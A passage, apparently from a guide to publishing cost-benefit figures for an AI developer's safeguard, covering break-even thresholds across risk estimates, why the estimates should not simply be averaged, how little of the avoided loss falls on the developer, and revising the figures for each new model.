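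The break-even row is easier to assess alongside the range of probabilities. To break even, the safeguard has to remove 40% of the risk at the central estimate but only 4% at the high estimate, which many people would find believable. At the low estimate, removing all of the risk would avoid just $5 million a year, so the safeguard can't pay for itself. People who disagree about the purchase can use these figures to find out whether they disagree about the danger or about the safeguard.

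Readers should not simply average the range. If the three risk estimates were equally likely, the expected avoided loss would be $92.5 million a year and the ROI about 360%, but 90% of that benefit would come from the highest estimate. A developer that publishes an average should say how much weight it gives each estimate and why.

The row on whose losses are counted matters most to people outside the company. Only $5 million a year of the avoided loss would fall on the developer, so a regulator who sees both figures knows that the developer has little financial reason to keep paying for the safeguard.

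Among the unpriced items, larger failures would make the safeguard more valuable if it also works against them, while product delays would make it more expensive. The developer should revise the page whenever it releases a new model, because the old safeguard may not work on it.
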